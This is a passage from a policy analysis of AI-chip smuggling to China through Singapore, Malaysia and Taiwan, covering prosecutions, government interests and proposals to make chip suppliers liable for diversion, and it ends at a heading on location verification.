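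The charge of fraud by false representation suits a transit country because prosecutors probably don't have to prove that the servers reached China or contained US-controlled chips. They have to show that the buyer knew its statement about the end user was false. Records of shipments to Malaysia would not be enough to show this, because a Singapore company can run its own servers there, but evidence that someone else took over the servers would be. Because the offence lies in what the buyer told the supplier, it could probably also cover servers that never entered Singapore.

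| Date | Charges in Singapore |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alan Wei, Aperia's chief executive, Aaron Woon, its head of sales, and Li Ming: fraud |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer: fraud |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life: false representation. Wei, Woon and Lim: money laundering as well as fraud. Li: fraudulent trading as well as fraud |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, a director of a Singapore firm: 41 charges |

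Shi's charges concern 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Most of the charges are for consenting to fraud in the purchase of the servers. If each server held eight chips at about $31,000 apiece, the 917 were worth roughly $230 million, though some may already be counted in the $390 million of servers in the case. The US charges cover between 6% and 20% of the value of diverted chips, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. Adding the $390 million of servers would raise that share to between 9% and 23%, if they all went to China.

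The police have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, together roughly US$44 million. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) links to an earlier report that Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million of criminal gains on a house, presumably this one. That is about US$30 million, or 8% of $390 million. If the money was his profit on those sales, he alone earned nearly the 10% margin assumed for a reseller in the earlier examples.

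The frozen house is also relevant to Shavell's point that fines do little to deter people who cannot pay them. A reseller's company may have no assets while its owner is rich, and the local police are much better placed than BIS to freeze the owner's property.

Wei pleaded not guilty in July (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). As of mid-November, 21 months after the first charges, no convictions had been reported in the case, and the reports of Shi's charges gave no trial date.

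### When the supplier is the victim

Dell, Super Micro and Asus are the alleged victims in this case, so they face no fine from it. A conviction might even protect them, because if BIS asked what they knew about these orders, they could cite a court's finding that the customer had lied to them. That would lower *q*, the earlier formula's term for the chance that the authorities hold the seller liable for a diversion they have traced.

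The prosecutions may also deter some buyers from diverting chips, which would lower *s*, the chance that a given order is bad. A supplier who ships without checking could then expect to lose less. Punishing buyers can therefore reduce diversion while leaving suppliers with slightly less reason to check.

Still, the case gives suppliers a better reason to ask for the end user's name in writing. A signed certificate may not stop a smuggler, but in Singapore a false one can be the basis of a fraud charge. If the supplier never asks who the end user is, prosecutors have no false statement on which to base that charge.

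A trial could also embarrass the suppliers. The defendants have an interest in arguing that the suppliers knew, or didn't care, where the servers were going, and the suppliers' emails would be the obvious evidence. If a supplier had asked few questions, its checks might then be discussed in open court, and BIS could read reports of the trial.

The charge is hard to apply when the supplier's staff or owners are part of the scheme, as Earthmade's owner allegedly was. A buyer has not deceived a reseller whose owner knows the truth, so prosecutors in Singapore would have to identify a victim further up the supply chain or charge a different offence.

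Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, four months before their joint check with BIS. They found insufficient evidence to prosecute Alice Huang over Megaspeed. Tham (2026) reports in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that they gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information to the police and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of the company continues. If Megaspeed truthfully told its suppliers that it would install the servers in Malaysia and rent them out, it may not have committed fraud, even if Alibaba paid for them.

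### Malaysia's permits and inquiries

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send AI chips of US origin out of the country, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Customs officers can now stop a shipment that has no permit without having to show that anyone lied to a supplier or broke an American rule. The requirement took effect after Earthmade's alleged shipments through Malaysia.

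Malaysian officers have made seizures under the permit rule, or at least while it was in force. In October 2026 they seized AI chips worth 49.5 million ringgit (about US$12 million) at the country's main airport and said they were closing in on a smuggling syndicate, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). This is evidently the $12.2 million shipment that *Fortune* reported. Together with the servers seized in June, the chips are worth less than a hundredth of the unexplained gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, though that gap mostly predates the permit.

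Export permits are also hard to enforce without import records. On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the US to name the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. He said his officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). If officials don't know that a company received 500 servers, they won't notice that it has only 300 left. Nvidia and the server makers already hold the information Malaysia requested, at least for their own sales.

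Malaysian police have been investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia AI chips since April 2025. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said in November 2026 that they were looking into whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part. He called the inquiry very complex and announced no charges. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) lists the other agencies involved, including the central bank, the tax authority and customs, with the trade ministry in the lead. They are working under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010.

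The government has been less consistent about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. On 10 November, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether lawfully. It said it had not "cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026). On the same day, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he had seen no indication that Megaspeed was sending Nvidia chips out of the country. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that on 19 November a deputy minister told parliament the government would review shipments for illegal re-exports.

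These statements can all be true if the police inquiry was about smuggling in general and nobody had looked closely at Speedmatrix. That would be surprising, because BIS had visited Speedmatrix's parent company in June 2025 and the *New York Times* had published its investigation that October. The ministry says its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix is a tenant were routine monitoring, so the visits are not much evidence either way.

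### The indictment in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China. One of them worked for Nvidia and two had worked for Super Micro. The headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number charged as eight.

The servers contained Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that suppliers may not sell to China. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, 74 servers reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. A plan to send another 56 failed, and those servers are still in Taiwan. Some of the defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, created fake websites and falsified information about the orders.

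The scheme was much smaller than the one that US prosecutors describe at Super Micro, but it reveals more about Nvidia. Prosecutors in this case call an Nvidia manager, whom they identify only by the surname Chang, the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the chips. (He is not the Steven Chang in the American case, who worked for Super Micro.) If prosecutors are right about his job, Nvidia could decide whether to release chips for a particular order even though Super Micro was making the servers. Like the Thai order of 2024, that would be evidence against Jensen Huang's claim that he could not answer for his customers' sales.

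The prosecutors also say that a purchase of more than eight high-end servers requires company staff to visit the client. This is probably a company policy, since BIS only recommends site visits. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but a buyer who learns of it can split an order to stay under it. The shipment through Japan consisted of eight servers, the largest number that would not have required a visit, though that may be a coincidence. The 50 servers that went through Indonesia should have led to a visit if they were a single order. Either nobody visited, or the visit failed to expose the scheme.

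Prosecutors are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager. The charges remain unproven. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations, and Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation.

For a supplier's staff, this may be the most worrying case so far. A salesperson in Taipei who helps a doubtful order through has more reason to fear a Taiwanese prison than an American one, as long as he stays out of the United States. In the earlier example, the salesperson stood to gain from vouching for a doubtful customer because the chance of punishment was only 0.6%. Local prosecutors can raise that chance by charging employees, even if BIS doesn't change how it treats the employer. The companies still have less to fear, because the reported defendants are all individuals.

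### What each government has to gain

In the first half of 2026, data centres accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit (about US$23 billion) of approved investment in Malaysia, or 44% of the total, compared with 0.4% in 2021. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data-centre investment since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, and its government had little reason to ask if it wanted to keep those customers.

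Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. If the limit already applied to Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia had a contractual reason to find out how much of Megaspeed's business came from Alibaba. The limit would be difficult to check without the partner's contracts.

Malaysia's interests shifted in November 2026, when BIS began to require a licence for AI chips going there. The data centres are worth little without the chips, and access to the chips now depends on American trust. Bankers told Teoh that about half of financing deals for planned data centres had stalled even before the announcement. YTL Power, which owns the data-centre business of an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in a week as investors wondered how much of its capacity Megaspeed was renting. One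 banker said that no lender would deal with a company once the US had begun investigating it. Landlords and banks therefore have a new reason to find out who the tenants are, and a supplier could use what they learn.

By 18 November, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) had reported that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the American requirements once Washington had officially communicated them. The government has been under intense pressure for only a few weeks, so it is too early to call this a settled change of policy, although the July 2025 permit suggests that it was already moving in this direction.

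Singapore has less to lose from strict enforcement. Most of the chips billed there never enter the country, and Prime Minister Wong said he thought Singapore could manage the effect of the new American rules on trade passing through it. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use. Singapore's economy also depends partly on a reputation for honest business, which a smuggling scandal damages. These interests give Singapore a reason to prosecute the worst offenders, but a weaker reason to investigate every trading company that invoices servers from an office there, because such offices bring in business and most are presumably legitimate.

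China has long been the largest trading partner of both Singapore and Malaysia, so neither government wants to be seen enforcing US export controls for Washington. Fraud charges also let Singapore prosecute someone for lying to Dell without taking a position on whether China should have the chips.

Taiwan has its own reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, because the Chinese government claims the island and has not ruled out using force to take it. Taiwan's server makers also depend on Nvidia and on American goodwill. But Taiwan also has a reason to avoid strict enforcement, since the people it would have to investigate work in its most important industry.

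### Singapore's complaint about American help

On 12 November 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in its investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Singapore had asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker. The ministry's complaint also covered Super Micro, which is part of Singapore's wider inquiry. Prime Minister Wong, asked about the US response on 24 November, said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming."

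The American agencies have not answered this complaint directly. When Garekar put it to them for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (2026), the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department referred to its March announcement of the Super Micro arrests. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that Washington was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new export rules, according to The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026). He was praising Singapore's help to the United States, so his remark does not rule out that the United States has done little to help Singapore.

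Washington may have had good reasons to hold back information. American prosecutors were running a criminal investigation, and secrecy rules restrict what they can disclose about evidence before a grand jury. US officials also suspect espionage in the Megaspeed affair, which Beijing denies, so some evidence may come from intelligence agencies. But the two governments need each other's records. Singapore can question a company's directors and search its bank accounts, while American investigators can obtain the suppliers' sales records and find out which servers the company bought. Prime Minister Wong has said that Singapore lacks full information on where the chips end up and is still trying to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips and verify the documents.

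Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that neither Singapore nor the US had made a formal request about Megaspeed, although most of the company's servers were supposed to be in data centres in the region and BIS had been investigating for about two years. A supplier could reasonably conclude from this that the governments were not yet sharing information, and that anyone was unlikely to check its invoices against the Malaysian customs records that might contradict them.

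AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Singapore and the US have agreed to keep open lines of communication about the investigations. Prime Minister Wong has described plans to share information and create a mechanism for the US to do its own enforcement in Singapore. These plans would raise the chance of tracing a diversion only if BIS, which had a single officer for the region in mid-2025, could send people to make the checks.

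## Proposals to make suppliers answer for diversion

The chip designer in the earlier example would lose $60 million by refusing a doubtful $100 million order, and an expected $1.8 million by shipping it. Most proposals to close that gap would raise the chance that the authorities trace a diversion (*p*), the chance that they then hold the seller liable (*q*), or the amount the seller has to pay. In November 2026, BIS instead began to require licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

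| Proposal | Who is behind it | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for a customer's diversion | Mainly economists | Not among the chip measures in the defence bill | *q* |
| Duty to track chips and report problems | Chip Security Act (Cotton, Huizenga) | Expected in the defence bill | *p*, and through it *q* |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (Warner, Rounds) | Passed the Senate in May 2026 | *p* |
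| Deposits, bonds or insurance | Economists | Not among the chip measures in the defence bill | What a poor seller can lose |
| Personal liability for executives | Models from other industries | Not among the chip measures in the defence bill | What the decision-maker can lose |
| Licensing | BIS | In force since 19 November | Who decides |

### The chip bills in Congress

In July 2026 senior senators were preparing to add three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. Of the three, only the Chip Security Act would make suppliers keep track of chips they have already sold. The AI Overwatch Act covers Blackwell sales, and the MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

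Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good place to attach bills that might otherwise stall. This year's bill has moved slowly. Senate Democrats voted in July against opening debate, objecting to its cost and to the Iran war. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

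Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, the day Jensen Huang testified to Scott's committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) says in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and, citing Bloomberg, that congressional leaders could release the text within days. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain. Congress had not passed the act as of 5 December.

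### Liability for what a customer does

After the Super Micro indictment, FDD called for stronger due-diligence laws but did not say what they should require. Congress could make sellers strictly liable, so that a seller pays whenever its customer diverts the chips. It could instead adopt a negligence rule, under which the seller pays only if it skipped checks a careful seller would have made. BIS's abandoned 2004 proposal, with its "reasonable person" test, would have been a step towards a negligence rule.

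Strict liability would raise *q* to 1. The expected cost of shipping the $100 million order would then be $9 million. That is too little to deter the designer, but it is close to the $10 million profit that a server maker with a 10% margin would give up by refusing the order.

Under a negligence rule, a seller can escape liability altogether by checking its buyers, but that may not be enough to make a designer check. Suppose a free check reveals every buyer who means to divert. A designer that skips it expects to lose $9 million. A designer that checks finds a bad buyer three times in ten and gives up $60 million each time, so it loses $18 million on average. It would rather risk the fine unless the authorities trace more than one diversion in five. The server maker would lose only $3 million on average by checking, so it would be willing to pay up to $6 million for the check.

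Real checks miss some bad buyers, and a negligence rule gives sellers a reason to choose checks that miss many. If a court would accept either a quick look at the company register or a month of tracing the buyer's money as careful, both protect the seller from liability equally well, and the quick look loses fewer orders. The law would therefore have to define precisely what a careful seller does.

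Suppliers object that they cannot see where their chips go after the first buyer. *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Huang blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain and that lawmakers did not accept this. The objection is reasonable for TSMC, but less so for Nvidia, which tried to verify a Thai end user in 2024 and sets terms for the cloud companies it certifies. Strict liability also gives Nvidia a reason to choose server makers that check their customers, and to write contracts that make server makers pay if they don't, without requiring Nvidia to watch every server itself.

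A second objection is that liability would drive American suppliers out of legitimate markets and leave those markets to Chinese rivals. This objection becomes stronger as detection improves. If the authorities trace diversions at the rate assumed for today, strict liability would add $300,000 to the seller's expected cost on a $100 million order from a buyer with a 1% chance of diverting. No seller would refuse the order over that amount. But if the authorities traced nine diversions in ten, a server maker with a 10% margin would refuse any buyer it thought had more than about a 4% chance of diverting. Many honest new data-centre companies in Malaysia would look at least that risky.

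The best reply is to make honest buyers easier to recognise. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is lobbying for the bill, argues in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that if companies can prove where their chips are, Washington can allow more exports without allowing more diversion. It also says that Chinese rivals could not replace American suppliers because Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. That figure appears to date from 2025, and Chinese production may have grown a good deal since.

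Heavy liability may also discourage a seller from investigating its own sales, as Arlen and Kraakman warned. Reducing the fine for sellers that disclose would help only if the reduction were larger than the one Bosch received. If the authorities trace one diversion in ten, a seller that stays silent about a diverted $100 million order expects to pay $20 million at the maximum rate, so the fine after disclosure would have to be lower than that. But such a low fine would also do less to deter the sale. A higher chance of tracing would ease this conflict by raising the expected fine for silence.

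### A duty to know the user and report

BIS already gives suppliers something like a duty to know the final user of the few chips it lets them sell to China. Under its January 2026 rule, the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring continuing proof that exported AI chips have not been diverted.

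Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version a week later. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House defence bill. Both revisions changed the duty to report suspected diversion.

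| Version | What the supplier would report | Must the Commerce Department require it? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, with the wrong user, or tampered with | Yes, within 180 days |
| March 2026 | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including evidence of tampering | Yes, within a year |
| June 2026 | The same | No, its rule "may include" the duty |

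The March version matters most for sellers that would rather not know where their chips go. As Cotton introduced it, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) did not require a company to report anything if it had received no information. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which requires a company to report a lack of confirmation once it has had reasonable time to verify or repair the security mechanism. A seller that stayed silent would then break the law even if it never learned where the chips went.

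This would raise *p*, because the supplier would tell BIS about missing chips. It would also raise *q*, because a supplier that filled a customer's next order after receiving such an alert could hardly deny having seen a red flag. If *q* rose to 1, the designer would refuse the doubtful $100 million order once the authorities traced more than two-thirds of diversions. If the buyer were certain to divert the chips, tracing one-fifth of diversions would be enough.

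The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), could have a much smaller effect, because the Commerce Department could leave out the reporting duty. After consulting other departments and notifying Congress, the department could also waive any requirement that unduly burdened American competitiveness and met two further conditions. The waiver is one answer to the objection about Chinese rivals, but suppliers could lobby the department to grant it.

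In other respects the June text is broader than Cotton's. His reporting duty applied only to firms that had received a licence "or other authorization". Suppliers needed no licence for most sales to Singapore and Malaysia at the time, so they could have argued that the duty didn't cover the shipments now in dispute. The June text would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user, and demand that information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chip. None of its requirements apply to chips in the United States, so a supplier would still have no duty under the bill to track chips it sold to a company like Hao Global or Aivres.

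If the department allowed it, suppliers could choose among several kinds of proof, including on-site audits and signed statements from a trusted American company. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that the bill should call for random audits instead of "periodic" ones. The Super Micro indictment supports her point, because the defendants allegedly had time to set out thousands of dummy servers before a planned audit in August 2025.

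The direct cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require the equivalent of ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. The office expects the information that unlicensed firms would have to provide to be readily available, which weakens the claim that suppliers cannot know their customers' customers. It also expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. If it is right about penalties, the threat of a fine would hardly change, and the bill would have to work mainly by helping suppliers and BIS find missing chips.

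The technology industry has lobbied against the bill. But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to a November MIT Technology Review report cited by Newsroom America.

### Paying insiders to come forward

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, but it still needed House approval at that point. It is not one of the three bills reportedly going into the defence act.

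The bill would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected because of their information, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill also promises whistleblowers confidentiality and protection from retaliation. It is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reports of financial fraud.

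The maximum civil fine on a $100 million order is about $200 million, so a whistleblower could receive between $20 million and $60 million. The salesperson in the earlier example earned a $200,000 commission for helping the order through. A colleague who had seen the emails could earn at least a hundred times as much by sending them to BIS, if BIS imposed and collected the maximum fine.

Large-scale diversion needs many helpers, which makes rewards for whistleblowers promising. Ting-Wei Sun allegedly expected to need about 100 people to stage the dummy servers, and any of them might have talked. Evidence from other industries also suggests that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds studied in American health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share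 of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries.

Anonymous tips in the Thai and Singapore cases show that some people report suspected diversion without a reward. The 60-day rule might shorten delays like the two years between the Thai tip and the charges. But the bill provides no new money, and the same investigators would have to handle more tips.

Rewards are paid out of fines, so they depend on the violator's ability to pay. A whistleblower at a reseller with $5 million in assets would receive at most $1.5 million, and nothing if the owners had already moved the assets out of the company. No supplier has yet been fined for a customer's diversion, so an insider at a chip designer or server maker might also doubt that a reward would ever come. Rewards would therefore work better alongside a liability rule that made such fines more likely.

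### Deposits, bonds and insurance

Fines do little to deter a reseller that can disappear before paying them. Shavell's minimum-asset requirement addresses this problem, and a bond is a more flexible version of it. The reseller, or a financial company acting for it, promises to pay the government a fixed sum if the chips go missing. Customs authorities already use this method for goods in transit. In the European Union, a trader who moves goods across the customs territory before paying duty generally provides a guarantee that lasts until the goods arrive. The Chip Security Act does not require a bond.

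Suppose BIS required a $40 million bond on the $100 million order, and kept the money unless the reseller could show after a year that the servers were still with the declared user. BIS would no longer have to trace the servers to China or prove what the reseller knew. If the check was reliable, a reseller that saw a 30% chance of diversion would expect to lose $12 million, more than its $10 million profit.

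Few small resellers have $40 million, so most would have to pay somebody else to guarantee it. A guarantor that saw a 30% chance of losing the money would charge at least $12 million, which would stop the sale. For a buyer with a 1% chance of diverting the chips, it could charge a little over $400,000, so honest customers would cost less to supply. The guarantor would also have a strong reason to investigate buyers, because it would earn nothing from the sale of the chips.

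Ordinary liability insurance would be less suitable than a bond. If an insurer paid the fine and could not recover the money from the reseller, the reseller would have less reason to be careful. A guarantor under a bond normally has a right to recover what it pays. That right is worth little if the reseller has no assets, so the guarantor would probably ask for security in advance, such as a claim on the owner's house.

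The government could instead take a deposit from the buyer and return it when the chips reached the end of their useful life. To stop diversion on its own, the deposit would have to be at least as large as the buyer's gain from reselling the chips. Smuggled chips have sold in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer could gain $50 million to $100 million by reselling the $100 million order. Many honest cloud companies could not tie up that much money. A bond on the seller can be smaller because it only has to exceed the seller's profit.

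### Making executives answer personally

Executives who take part in diversion can already go to prison, as the charges against Liaw show. Those who avoid learning about it face much lighter legal consequences. According to Mollman and Feldman, Senator Pete Ricketts called at the December hearing for Nvidia's board members to be subpoenaed, but a subpoena would only require them to answer questions.

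One stronger model in American law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts. A wilfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. A similar law could require a chip supplier's chief executive to certify that the company had traced the owners and funding of every large customer. This would make it harder to claim later that nobody had asked about a customer's owners or funding. However, an executive could still rely on false assurances from subordinates, and prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness.

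Food and drug law goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. Prosecutors did not have to show intent. The fine was only $250, which may be one reason courts have tolerated such a broad rule. A similar rule that carried a long prison sentence would be much harder to justify.

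Personal liability is a strong deterrent because employees receive only a small part of the profit from an order. If the authorities held the salesperson in the earlier example liable every time they traced a diversion, the expected penalty would rise from $60,000 to $300,000, more than the $200,000 commission, and the salesperson would no longer vouch for the buyer. The same change in *q* would not stop a chip designer from shipping.

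However, a manager who bears the penalty but gets little of the profit will refuse many honest buyers too. Good candidates may also turn down the job of chief compliance officer if they could be punished for a customer's lie. And an American rule would do little to a sales manager in Taipei who could stay out of reach of US authorities.

### Leaving the decision to the state

McGuire thinks the Nvidia hearings illustrated the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". Under the November 2026 rule, BIS takes back part of that work. A supplier that wants to ship AI chips to one of the five countries must now name the buyer to BIS and wait for an answer. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters must report any sales under the exception for US-headquartered companies. BIS allowed 30 days for certain shipments already in transit, and will take comments on the rule until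 19 January 2027.

BIS loses no profit when it refuses an order. It also sees every supplier's licence applications, so a buyer it has refused cannot simply go to another supplier, as Megaspeed reportedly did after Nvidia cut it off. A seller that ships without a licence is liable whether or not it knew of any diversion, which brings *q* much closer to 1 for those shipments.

Licensing may give sellers less reason to investigate buyers whose orders BIS approves. The seller must still tell BIS the truth and stop if it learns of a planned diversion, but it can point to the licence if the buyer later turns out to be smuggling. BIS officials will also see many of the same false leases and end-user certificates that sellers see. Company-1 was a large customer with warehouses and helpful staff, and a licensing officer might not have refused it. BIS could reduce this problem by attaching conditions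 to each licence, such as a later site visit by someone the seller does not choose.

BIS has limited staff to review licence applications, and the new rule adds a stream of them from one of the fastest-growing markets for data centres. Slow decisions would hurt honest buyers, but if BIS rushed its reviews, the licence would become a formality. Smugglers can also move to countries outside the rule. The defendants in Taiwan allegedly set up a company in Japan, which is not one of the five countries it covers.

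The executive branch can also change the rule when its priorities change, and this administration or a future one could relax it as part of a trade deal. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the executive branch issued the rule on 16 November, just as President Trump was leaving for a trip on which he would meet Xi Jinping. Officials have to answer for the results of such decisions, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

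Singapore's government responded that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It said it was talking to American officials about the details.

### Chips that reached Russia

Suppliers have already faced pressure to prevent diversion of other kinds of chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, investigators kept finding American components in Russian missiles and drones. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips had been found in these weapons. The companies had stopped selling to Russia, but their products kept reaching it through distributors and resellers in other countries.

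In findings published in September 2024, the subcommittee's majority staff criticised the companies for auditing distributors unevenly and doing too little to trace the chips found in weapons. The companies said they complied with export law and opposed the illegal use of their products. Both accounts could be true, because American law did not generally require manufacturers to audit their distributors. The inquiry is therefore weak evidence about how a binding duty would work, but it suggests that public criticism and voluntary checks were not enough.

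The objection about distant buyers is strongest for cheap chips. Many of the components in Russian weapons, for example, are ordinary chips that cost a few dollars and also go into cars and household appliances. Manufacturers sell them in enormous numbers, and a reseller can post a bag of them to a new customer. A $1,000 inquiry into each buyer would often cost more than the chips.

An AI server costs about $250,000, so the same inquiry would add 0.4% to the price of a single machine. The server also needs a data centre with ample power, and its buyer often needs repairs and software. A supplier of AI servers can reasonably bear duties that would be unworkable for a supplier of general-purpose chips. Nvidia and AMD sell both, so a law would have to define the covered products narrowly. The June version of the Chip Security Act does this by limiting its requirements to products designed or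 marketed for data centres.

### Banks that report too much

Banks have had a reporting duty for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, an American bank must generally report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, and must not tell the customer about the report. A bank can face heavy penalties for failing to report, but is normally not penalized for filing a report that turns out to be useless.

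Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed that fining banks too heavily for missed reports can make their reports less useful. Banks respond by also reporting transactions they think are probably harmless, so officials can no longer tell which cases the banks consider serious. Takáts concluded that smaller fines could produce more useful information, and suggested charging banks a fee for each report.

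American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found in 2018 that a median of about 4% of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so they probably use a larger share than that.

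AI chip suppliers have far fewer customers than banks do, so they would file fewer reports. But the March version of the Chip Security Act has a broad reporting trigger. If a supplier checked 500,000 chips abroad every week, and one in a thousand failed to respond each time for innocent reasons such as a network fault, it would have 26,000 failures to explain in a year. The time allowed for verification and repair should remove most of them. BIS could also ask for one report per customer, stating how many chips are missing and for how long, which would make a missing cluster easier to spot.

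The duty has not made every bank vigilant. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after holding down compliance spending and leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. Prosecutors could use the failure to monitor against the bank without showing that it knew about each criminal transfer. They could not do the same to a chip supplier today.

Banks have legal protection if a customer sues them over a report they filed. The June text of the Chip Security Act gives suppliers no comparable protection, and a report could help BIS show that the supplier had sold to a diverter. Congress could make suppliers more willing to report by specifying that a prompt report could not itself be used to fine them for the original sale.

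Many banks have also avoided risk by dropping customers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had limited or refused accounts for customers considered high risk for money laundering, because these customers attract regulatory scrutiny. Some were presumably criminals, but many ran ordinary businesses that handled a lot of cash.

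If chip suppliers had to answer for a customer's diversion, they could refuse to sell to new cloud companies in Southeast Asia, which would cost them little while chips are scarce. Under a licensing system, BIS could approve a buyer after examining its owners and funding, then hold the supplier liable only for what it hid from BIS or learned later. The supplier would then have less reason to refuse an honest Malaysian company merely because it was new.

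## Checking where a chip is after sale

According to Hanson, Jensen Huang wrote in his Senate statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because it is too complex. Location verification, which uses technical or physical methods to confirm where a chip is after sale, would give suppliers more information than their invoices do. The technical methods let a chip that is switched on and connected reply directly to its designer, no matter how many firms have resold it.

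### How the delay method works

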